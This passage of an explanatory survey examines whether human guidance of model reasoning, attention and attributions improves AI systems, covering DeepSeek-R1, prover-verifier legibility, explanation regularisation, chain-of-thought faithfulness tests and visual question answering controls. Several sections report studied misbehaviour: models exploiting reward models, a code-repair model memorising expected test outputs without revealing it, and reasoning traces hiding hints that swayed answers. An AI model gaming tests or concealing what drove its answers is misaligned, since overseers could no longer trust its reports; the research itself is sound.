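Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and all of them follow the format. Each correct attempt gets A = 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes everything in the correct attempts more likely, including any bad steps.

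On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The reasoning traces also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The reinforcement learning stage included no demonstrations of this behavior, though it resembles what a careful person does. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

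Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gave them up for several reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may label steps poorly, and people cannot label enough of them. The model in training also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. Guo and colleagues still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

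These objections to scoring steps are practical, and none of them implies that human reasoning is a bad standard. Models can also exploit learned scorers that judge only the final response. When DeepSeek trained a model with a reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

### What readable reasoning costs

DeepSeek trained its main model, DeepSeek-R1, with a reward it had not used for R1-Zero. The reward equaled the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, and coding scores fell slightly.

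DeepSeek also brought back example solutions, but made them from R1-Zero's own traces instead of having people write them from scratch. The researchers kept readable traces that led to correct answers. Annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Training on these examples therefore taught the model R1-Zero's methods in more human wording. The researchers mainly wanted to please users, and they acknowledged that this style might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

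The table shows accuracy at four points.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the examples | R1 after its first RL stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
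| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

When its score dropped after the examples, R1 had only imitated them and had not begun reinforcement learning, so the drop was not caused by making its output readable. Its 59.0% on AIME is a large gain for a few thousand examples, given that R1-Zero started from 15.6%.

The scores after the first stage of reinforcement learning make a fairer comparison. At that point R1 scored 4 and 14 points lower than R1-Zero on the two mathematics contests and 5 points lower on science, but 13.5 points higher on programming. The limit on trace length may explain part of the deficit. Late in training, R1-Zero could write traces twice as long as R1 could at this stage, and R1-Zero's accuracy had jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit.

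The final R1 caught up with R1-Zero on AIME but not on CNMO or GPQA. CNMO took place after the base model's training data cutoff, so R1-Zero's lead there is unlikely to come from memorized answers, but a single contest has few problems. The final R1 had also trained on about 800,000 further examples. These results are compatible with training on readable examples first somewhat reducing performance on hard mathematics and science, but not with a general cap on performance, because R1 was better at programming throughout.

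In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer tradeoff between accuracy and legibility in older models. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

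The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct. The prover was randomly assigned a helpful or sneaky role, and earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when helpful and wrong ones when sneaky. The sneaky solutions gave the verifier harder examples to learn from in the next round. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for the contractors to judge.

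By the end, the helpful solutions were much more accurate than those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and just as easy to judge. But they were less accurate than those of the model trained on answers alone, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the researchers' method. They used a single network for both roles, and they suspect this made the helpful solutions less accurate toward the end of each round. They also used the same text as the model's working and as its explanation to the reader, and note that separating the two might reduce or eliminate the loss.

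In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose training a solver only to be correct, then training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. If this works, checkable answers need not be less accurate. But the translation is not the reasoning that produced the answer, so it does not show that the solver's own process is sound.

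### How far this evidence reaches

A computer can check outcomes in Go and competition mathematics exactly and with little computation. R1-Zero's success depended on such checks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness was hard to determine. For tasks such as writing, it relied on supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, since longer training against a learned reward could lead the model to exploit the reward.

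Ought's argument for process supervision concerns tasks without a good outcome measure, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The tasks each side's argument covers can also change, because better checking software gives more tasks an exact outcome measure.

The argument also depends on how capable the model is. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve on AIME through reinforcement learning and tended to repeat themselves. In a later experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1's solutions scored 72.6%. The weaker model did much better with a procedure it was shown than with one it found alone. That procedure came from a stronger AI model, so the result supports training on demonstrations in general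 more than training on human demonstrations.

Another reply is that high scores on the trained task are weak evidence of how a model behaves out of distribution. The Go programs played the game they had trained on. R1 scored 75% on the 2025 AIME, which it could not have seen, but the contest was of a familiar kind. R1-Zero had mixed results on tasks its training did not target. Compared with the base model, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 46.6% at following instructions and rose from 20.1% to 30.3% on short factual questions. Some experiments test the claim more directly by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning on altered tasks, or by comparing full copying of human gaze with using gaze as a hint.

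R1-Zero also depended more on human methods than AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. R1-Zero's base model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, including many worked solutions in mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this enabled it to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages in the base model's training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

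To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, R1-Zero's developers repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before any of them. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. Qwen2-Math-7B had still learned from human mathematics, however. R1-Zero shows that a model that has already absorbed human procedures can then improve greatly without human demonstrations.

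## The view that models learn to look human without changing how they work

Some researchers doubt that a process loss changes how a model works. Both views so far assume that it does, and disagree about whether the change helps. A process loss depends on a measurement of the model, such as an attention map or a written solution, and training lowers the loss in whatever way is easiest. If the measurement is easier to change than the features that produce the answer, training will change the measurement and leave the features alone, so the model will mimic human processing only on the surface.

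The numbers in the cow and camel example left out this possibility because they were based on the assumption that a network using the background would always show this in its attribution. If a network used the background but its attribution fell entirely on the animal, its process loss would be 0. Its total loss would be 0.05 for every λ, below the shape rule's 0.08, so no value of λ would lead training to the shape rule. With the backgrounds swapped, this network would do as badly as one whose attribution showed that it used the background.

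A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do this fairly easily. Each of its layers passes information between positions in the input, so after a few layers, the numbers stored for the cow's position can also describe the grass around it. An attention map from the last layer shows only which positions that layer draws on, so it can highlight the cow even when the answer depends on the grass.

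Gradients can also fail when a network's output depends on the ground in steps. Suppose a network answers "camel" when the ground is sandier than a certain shade and "cow" when it is greener. In a photo of bright green grass, changing the green slightly barely affects the output, so the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the grass with sand would change the answer to "camel".

Training may not find solutions that only look human, even where they exist, and only experiments can show how often it does. When Ross and colleagues penalized gradients on the decoy digits, accuracy on the test set recovered, so the network must have largely stopped relying on the gray squares.

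### Guiding one attribution and checking the others

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) looked for mimicry in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They guided one attribution method during training and then examined the model with several others. If guidance makes a model rely more on the words people mark, the other methods should also show this greater reliance.

They trained a classifier to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the pre-trained language model BigBird-RoBERTa. They used a heuristic to turn existing human annotations into a rationale for each sentence. They ran each kind of training with 15 random seeds and tested the classifiers on reviews from other datasets, including Movies, IMDB, Yelp and Amazon.

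The study used two types of attribution. A local attribution reflects a single layer, in this case attention in the top layer. A global attribution reflects all or most of the network. Examples are attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of every layer, and input-times-gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. The study used each of these three methods in turn as the guide. It used DecompX, a global method that follows each word's contribution through the network, only as a check.

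In the first stage of the experiment, the classifiers minimized the usual combined loss. In the second, training had to keep the explanation loss below a strict limit, close to the lowest value that training on the rationales alone could reach. The table shows agreement with the rationales on in-distribution data. A score of 50 means marked words rank no higher than unmarked ones on average. The last two columns give F1, a measure of classification performance, on two of the out-of-distribution datasets.

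| Guided attribution | Its agreement, before → after | DecompX agreement | Movies F1 | Yelp F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention, combined loss | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Attention rollout, combined loss | 27.9 → 28.7 | 58.6 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Input-times-gradient, combined loss | 50.7 → 53.8 | 58.0 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
| Top-layer attention, strict limit | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
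| Attention rollout, strict limit | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, strict limit | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

Guiding top-layer attention had the effect the critics predict. The attention's agreement with the rationales more than doubled, but agreement as measured by DecompX, rollout and input-times-gradient barely changed. Ferreira and colleagues examined the network layer by layer and found that agreement had improved only at the top. They describe this as hacking the explanation loss, since the network could keep using unmarked words in lower layers that the loss did not reach. However, another global measure, ALTI, rose from 59.0 to 64.5, so the network's reliance on the marked words may have changed slightly.

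Out-of-distribution scores nevertheless rose slightly. The rollout run makes it hard to believe that they rose because the classifier had learned to use the right words, though the scores and attention maps alone would suggest this. With the combined loss, guidance barely changed even the attribution it was guiding, yet the score on Movies rose by 1.7 points. Much of the average gain came from fewer runs generalizing badly. An extra loss term might prevent some of those bad runs without teaching the classifier anything about the marked words, much as random maps helped in the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues.

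Under the strict limit, with a global attribution as the guide, the classifiers could no longer satisfy the loss by changing one layer, and the other attributions also moved toward the rationales. These classifiers relied more on the marked words but performed worse. Using input-times-gradient as the guide cut the Movies score to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds, and the in-distribution test score fell from 94.4 to 91.6. Greater reliance on human-marked words therefore cannot explain the earlier gain, since the gain appeared without that reliance and disappeared when training enforced it.

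The strict limit is an extreme setting, so a moderate increase in reliance might still help. But as Ferreira and colleagues raised λ, the classification loss grew while the explanation loss shrank, and across individual models, agreement with the rationales did not predict out-of-distribution performance. The experiment covers one task and one pre-trained model. Other work gives better evidence that models use the words that supervised attention highlights. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for instance, deleting the words that received the most attention weakened the classifier's predictions.

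### Measurements that are harder to satisfy

If the problem is a measurement that training can satisfy cheaply, a stricter measurement should help. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, strengthened the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues in this way. Their method, R4 (for "robustly right for the right reasons"), minimizes

loss = task loss + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

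Here x is the input, f is the model's output and ∇f is the gradient of that output with respect to the input. The mask m is 1 for features that an annotator marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The change ξ has a size of at most ε, and multiplying it by the mask (⊙) restricts it to the irrelevant features. The original penalty uses only the gradient for the training image, while R4 uses the largest gradient that any such change to the image can produce.

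In the example of the green ground, the original penalty would measure the gradient at bright green, where the output is flat. With a large enough ε, R4 would also measure it at the shades between green and sand, and would detect the step. If the gradient stays below δ throughout that range, changing the ground by up to ε can shift the output by no more than δ × ε, so the penalty limits how much the model can use the ground at all.

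Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the researchers built three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst, and Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 instead computes the range of values that each layer could produce and uses it to derive an upper limit on the gradient. This is safer, but the limit is often too high.

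They tested R4 on datasets with known shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst, usually one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Dataset | Labels only | Original gradient penalty | R4 (best variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with planted squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% (Cert) |
| Skin images with planted squares | 48.4% | 68.3% | 78.1% (Cert) |
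| Film reviews with planted words | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% (Adv) |
| Photos of skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% (Rand) |
| Photos of plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% (Cert) |

These are accuracies, so a model could not have raised them just by changing how its attributions looked. However, choosing the best variant for each dataset makes the method look better than it is. On the plant photos, Rand-R4 averaged only 66.5%, and its results varied greatly from run to run.

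A network can also easily satisfy a gradient penalty by becoming insensitive to the relevant parts of an image as well as the irrelevant ones. Ghitu and colleagues found that this happened with the original penalty on the lesion photos, where average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Rand-R4 raised average accuracy to 87.3%.

Guidance can therefore change which features a model uses, provided the measurement is hard to satisfy any other way. This is compatible with what Ferreira and colleagues found, because the human marks had different roles in the two cases. The masks for R4 covered features known to be misleading, such as planted squares. The unmarked words in a film review are often harmless or even informative, so a classifier that has to ignore them loses useful evidence.

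### Testing whether a trace reflects the reasoning

Training on written steps can fail in the same way. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for one example is

loss = −log P(steps | question) − log P(answer | question, steps)

A model can lower the loss on the steps by learning to write them as a person would, and the loss on the answer by learning to answer directly from the question. The loss does not require the answer to depend on the steps. Writing the steps may be the only practical way to solve a problem like parity, but on an easier problem the model may already have computed the answer by the time it writes the first step.

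People still often treat traces as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the subject and estimated that 21.7% made claims that depended on traces being faithful. People also rationalize their decisions after making them, so a model could imitate such an explanation perfectly without learning anything about how the person reached the decision.

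Researchers most often test a trace's faithfulness by planting a hint. For example, if a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, they ask again and add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the trace includes an acknowledgment of this. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers with such an acknowledgment.

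Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written explanations contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the ordering.

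Those models did not have the long reasoning traces that reinforcement learning later produced. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models that did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

Newer results are higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, some released as late as early 2026. Across 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option, the faithfulness rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

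These rates depend heavily on the judging method. Young's main judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%, moving the model from seventh place to first. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The gap between the two studies is therefore weak evidence that models have become more faithful.

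The results also depend on whether researchers read the model's reasoning trace or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the trace acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did.

Traces can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected solutions to hard problems in which the model had taken a plainly illogical step. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions in a separate conversation, it flagged a step as illogical in all 13 cases that people had confirmed. So the model could recognize this kind of error, but had not mentioned it while solving the problems.

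### What a missing hint shows

A trace may leave out the hint and still help produce the answer. Suppose a model reads that the professor favors C, writes an argument for C without mentioning the professor's preference, and chooses C because of that argument. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, call such a trace incomplete and object to counting it as unfaithful.

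One study tested three small models and found that at least 80% of traces failed the hint test. When each failed trace was replaced with an ellipsis, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so those traces had affected the answer. But where the rate was 20%, replacing the other 80% of the failed traces did not change the answer. A further analysis found that hints could influence answers partly through traces that never mentioned them.

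Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and found that at least one was more likely to mention the hint as the number of attempts grew. For one model and the professor hint, the chance reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. They think this suggests that a single trace leaves things out for lack of space. However, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 89% of the time even if each trace independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, so someone reading a single trace could still usually miss it. For two subtler types of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

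Editing the trace gives more direct evidence that it affects the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers chose questions whose answers almost always included a particular item, then inserted text into the trace to discourage the model from including that item. For the Qwen models tested, the share of answers that included the item fell from over 99% to below 15%. This shows that text in a trace can change an answer, but not that every step in an ordinary trace does.

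In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps in mathematical solutions. They cut a solution off before and after a step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. One solution contained two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first had no effect, while the second, which led the model to an error in the coordinates of a point, raised the probability of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Almost every solution to hard competition problems had at least one step that mattered, but many solutions to easier problems had none.

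Language models that read the traces were poor at picking out these steps. Training a model for the task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. A process reward model may therefore judge correctly that a step is valid without being able to tell whether the step affected the answer.

### Making the answer depend on the trace

Rewarding reasoning traces for looking faithful would bring back the original problem. Barez and colleagues note that penalizing reasoning that looks bad can change a model's wording more than its behavior. An alternative is to leave the wording alone and change how training adjusts the model.

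*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three conditions for a faithful trace. The trace C should nearly determine the answer A, leaving low uncertainty H(A | C). Given the trace, the prompt P should add almost no information about the answer (I(P; A | C) ≈ 0). Changing the trace should also change the answer. A model that follows a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in the trace fails the second condition, because the prompt then carries information about the answer that the trace lacks.

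Their most successful method changes which parts of an attempt contribute directly to weight updates during reinforcement learning. Normally the prompt, the trace and the answer all contribute, but in this method only the trace does. The reward still depends only on the outcome.

The researchers first trained a small model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed the hints but seldom mentioned them in its traces. With the new method, it mentioned them much more often and solved more of the problems with wrong hints. To test whether the mentions affected the answer, the researchers changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the trace. The answer depended mainly on the number in the prompt after ordinary training, but the number in the trace had at least as much influence after the new training.

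In a second task, a model had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. Under both kinds of training, it learned to store the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its traces almost never revealed this under ordinary training, but did so far more often under the new method.

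The researchers also used the new method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints in the test. The method did not lower accuracy on ordinary problems, and the model followed wrong hints about as often as one with ordinary training. When it followed a hint, its trace reflected the hint about 90% of the time, while under ordinary training that rate fell as training went on. The method therefore made the traces more faithful without using any human examples of reasoning.

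## Does human guidance beat random guidance?

If human guidance works by teaching a model what matters, guidance toward the wrong things should not help. But any extra loss term might help by stopping the model from fitting its training data too closely. Researchers have tested these two explanations most directly in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures.

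### A test that changes the usual answers

A model can often answer a question about a picture without using the picture. If most "what sport" questions in the training data have the answer "tennis", guessing "tennis" works well on an ordinary test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built VQA-CP to make this strategy fail. They grouped the questions in an existing dataset by their first few words and their correct answer, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

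The training and test sets had the same kinds of photo, and about 99% of the words in the test questions also appeared in training questions. A model that relied on the picture should therefore have done well, but existing models did not. The winner of the field's 2016 competition scored 59.7% on the original dataset, VQA v2, and 36.3% on VQA-CP.

### Two methods for using human maps

In 2019, two methods seemed to solve much of this problem by making models depend on the objects that people had found important. Both started from UpDn, a network that detects the objects in a picture and answers questions using a list of numbers describing each object.

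The first was HINT, which Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) described in *Taking a HINT*. It used maps from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and a question, and sharpened parts of the picture until they could answer. These maps covered about 6% of the data. HINT gives each object k a human score and a model score:

s_k = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

α_k = Σ_i ∂o/∂v_ki

E_in and E_out are the average intensity of the human map inside and outside the object's box. The model score α_k is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score, o, with respect to the numbers v_ki that describe the object. For each pair of objects that the human and model scores rank in opposite orders, HINT adds the difference between their model scores to the loss. For example, if people sharpened a skateboard and ignored a tree, but the model's scores are 0.1 for the skateboard and 0.4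 for the tree, HINT adds 0.3 to the loss.

Selvaraju and colleagues reported that HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights instead of its gradients left accuracy at 39.4%. They argued that later layers need not use what the attention selects, whereas gradients depend on the whole network. When they hid objects one at a time, the resulting changes in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with attention.

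Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, proposed the second method, SCR. It needs only a set of important objects, I, rather than a full ranking. Writing S(a, k) for the sensitivity of answer a to object k, and a* for the correct answer, its two losses are

L_infl = min over k in I of Σ_{j not in I} max(S(a*, j) − S(a*, k), 0)

L_crit = Σ_{a in B} w(a) · (S(a, k*) − S(a*, k*))

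The first loss is zero once some important object influences the correct answer at least as much as every unimportant object does. The second loss penalizes the model if k*, the important object that comes closest to meeting this condition, supports the wrong answers in B more than the correct one. B is a set of up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the correct one. For example, a sink should support "bathroom" rather than "bedroom", even if bedrooms are more common in training. The weight w(a) is small for wrong answers that mean nearly the same as the correct one.

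SCR reached 49.5% on VQA-CP with human-written explanations and 49.2% with human maps. But it also reached 48.5% when the important objects were those named in the question or answer, which required no human explanations. Human explanations therefore accounted for at most about one point of a ten-point gain.

### Random maps worked equally well

In the control experiment described earlier, Shrestha and colleagues retrained HINT with inverted and random maps. They gave SCR, whose human signal was written explanations, the same kinds of false signal. They also tested a version of each method that drew new random scores on every pass through the data instead of keeping them fixed. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

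| Method | Signal | VQA-CP test | VQA-CP training | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | None | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| HINT | Human | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| HINT | Inverted | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT | Random, fixed | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| HINT | Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| SCR | Human | 49.1% | 75.9% | 61.3% |
| SCR | Inverted | 49.2% | 75.7% | 59.1% |
| SCR | Random, fixed | 49.1% | 70.0% | 61.4% |
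| SCR | Random, redrawn | 49.2% | 69.6% | 61.5% |
| Score penalty | None | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

No model trained with a false signal scored more than 0.2 points below the one trained with the human signal on the VQA-CP test, and statistical tests found no significant difference between them. Every version also lost accuracy on its own training data and on VQA v2, where answer frequencies are the same in training and testing. A model that had learned to use the picture properly should not have lost accuracy on either.

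Selvaraju and colleagues reported a slight improvement on VQA v2. Shrestha and colleagues could reproduce it only when they kept training on the full dataset. When they trained only on the questions with human maps, as they had for VQA-CP, accuracy fell steadily.

Human guidance did have some effect on what the models used. With human scores, HINT's sensitivities had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the human maps, which is weak but higher than the 0.01 for UpDn and about 0.05 for HINT with random scores. In 70.2% of HINT's correct answers and 80.2% of SCR's, the most influential object was not among the three that the human annotations ranked highest.

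### How a meaningless penalty can help

The last row of the first table shows the simplest explanation for the gain. Shrestha and colleagues dropped the maps and trained with

loss = BCE(p, correct answer) + λ · BCE(p, 0)

Here p is the list of the model's scores for all possible answers, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far those scores are from their targets. The second term pushes every score toward zero, including the correct answer's. It pushes hardest on answers that score highly, which on VQA-CP are often the answers that were common in training. Applying the penalty to 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

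If all these losses work by making the model partly forget which answers were common in training, most of the benefit should appear on yes-or-no questions, because "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" is more common in the test. The results fit this prediction. In the next table, "other" questions have answers other than yes, no or a number.

| Method | Signal | Yes-or-no questions | Other questions |
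|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | None | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| HINT | Human | 65.2% | 47.5% |
| HINT | Random, fixed | 66.9% | 46.9% |
| SCR | Human | 70.3% | 48.0% |
| SCR | Random, fixed | 74.7% | 45.1% |
| Score penalty | None | 69.8% | 47.8% |

A model can improve on yes-or-no questions without using any visual information. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, a random-guessing baseline that favored answers that were rare in training got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right, but almost none of the others.

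SCR's overall scores were equal with the human and random signals, but on the other questions, which are harder to guess, it did almost three points better with the human signal. The human signal beat the penalty without maps by only 0.2 points, so most of the gap came from the random signal making the model worse. Studies that use random guidance as a control therefore also need to compare against an unguided model and a simple penalty.

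### A method that needed correct guidance

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS so that its losses would depend more on the content of the annotations. It adds four losses to the ordinary task loss. In the formulas, f(x) is the model's list of answer probabilities for input x, and y is the correct answer. The annotation e marks the important objects, x_e is the input with only those objects, and x_u is the input with only the unimportant ones. The researchers remove an object by replacing its numbers with −1s. The model's own attribution is ẽ, and ẽ_u is the part on unimportant objects.

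- Sufficiency: CrossEntropy(f(x_e), y). The model should answer correctly from the important objects alone.
- Uncertainty: KL(uniform, f(x_u)). Without the important objects, the model should find all answers about equally likely. KL measures the difference between two probability distributions.
- Invariance: ‖ẽ_u‖₁. Unimportant objects should have no influence on the answer.
- Alignment: −cos(e, ẽ). The model's attribution should point in the same direction as the annotation.

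HINT and SCR supervise only gradients. The sufficiency and uncertainty losses depend on the model's answers when objects are missing, so a model cannot reduce them by changing its attributions alone.

The next table shows accuracy after a VQA-CP-style change in answer frequencies. The "random objects hidden" column shows results for a control model trained to answer with randomly chosen objects removed, without any annotations.

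| Model and dataset | Labels only | Random objects hidden | VisFIS | VisFIS, random annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | 36.8% | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| UpDn, GQA | 31.8% | 31.7% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| UpDn, VQA-HAT | 28.8% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.8% | 71.8% |

With correct annotations, VisFIS beat every control. It also raised UpDn's in-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 71.4% to 72.8%, so its gains did not come from relying less on the training set's usual answers. In the same experiments, HINT and SCR generally did no better than training on labels alone, consistent with Shrestha and colleagues' findings.

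The gap of more than ten points between correct and random annotations on CLEVR-XAI overstates the benefit, because random annotations did harm, mostly through the sufficiency loss, which forced the model to answer from objects that often had nothing to do with the question. When Ying and colleagues randomized only the annotations for the invariance loss, accuracy was 44.2%, slightly above the full method, so that part of VisFIS did not need correct annotations. The 4.7-point lead over hiding random objects is the fairest measure of what the annotations added.

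Even that lead may be an overestimate. On three other random splits of CLEVR-XAI into training and test questions, VisFIS beat training on labels alone by 2.4 to 3.4 points, compared with 7.0 on the main split.

The gain was also much smaller with LXMERT, a stronger model that had already learned from large collections of pictures and text. VisFIS raised its accuracy by only one point. LXMERT had plenty of room to improve, since it scored 13 points lower when answer frequencies changed, but VisFIS narrowed that gap by only about half a point. This would make sense if guidance mostly supplies knowledge that a better-trained model already has, but one model on one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule.

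Of these datasets, only VQA-HAT used maps that people made by sharpening blurred pictures, and there VisFIS beat the best control by 1.9 points. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes, with masks that mark exactly the objects each question concerns. For GQA, the researchers derived the relevant objects from the program that had generated each question. The results show that correct information about relevant objects can help, but they are weaker evidence that human attention provides it.

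### Human-looking explanations as evidence

Ying and colleagues found that plausible explanations tended to accompany correct answers only when the explanations were also faithful. By one of their two tests, an explanation was highly faithful if keeping only its top-ranked objects lowered the model's confidence by no more than one percentage point.

Comparing whole models hides this pattern. The average plausibility of a model's explanations correlated only weakly with its accuracy (0.14). A model could be accurate despite implausible explanations because many of them were unfaithful, meaning they didn't accurately reflect how the model reached its answers.

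The researchers then tried three scores meant to show whether a model is right for the right reasons: its accuracy when given only the important objects, its confidence when given only the unimportant ones, and how often its answer stayed the same when unimportant objects changed. They measured these scores for 100 models on in-distribution data and used them to predict accuracy after the shift.

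The three scores cannot replace a direct test of generalization, because they did not improve predictions of out-of-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and adding the scores gave 0.85. The best score had a correlation of only 0.33 by itself. VisFIS improved all three scores, but it trains on closely related objectives, so that improvement is not independent evidence of better reasoning.

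### What a sound control requires

The false signal should keep everything about the human signal except the information under test. Giving each picture the human map from another picture does this better than using random numbers, because the swapped maps keep realistic shapes and people's general tendencies, such as looking at the center. Studies of language inference have used random attention as a similar control, and some gaze studies have used shuffled recordings.

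Both runs also need the same training examples. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* notes that the questions with human maps have answer frequencies closer to those of VQA-CP's test set than the rest of the training data do, so extra training on those questions could help whatever the maps show. The paper also recommends tuning the controls as carefully as the new method, repeating runs with different random seeds, and never choosing settings by their score on the out-of-distribution test. Ying and colleagues chose their settings using in-distribution data.

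The test must be hard to pass without using the picture. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) measured whether correct answers on several popular tests depended on the relevant objects. On a larger version of the GQA test that Ying and colleagues had used, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly after the answer frequencies were changed, but about two thirds of those correct answers did not depend properly on the relevant objects. The change had removed one shortcut, but the model could still use others.

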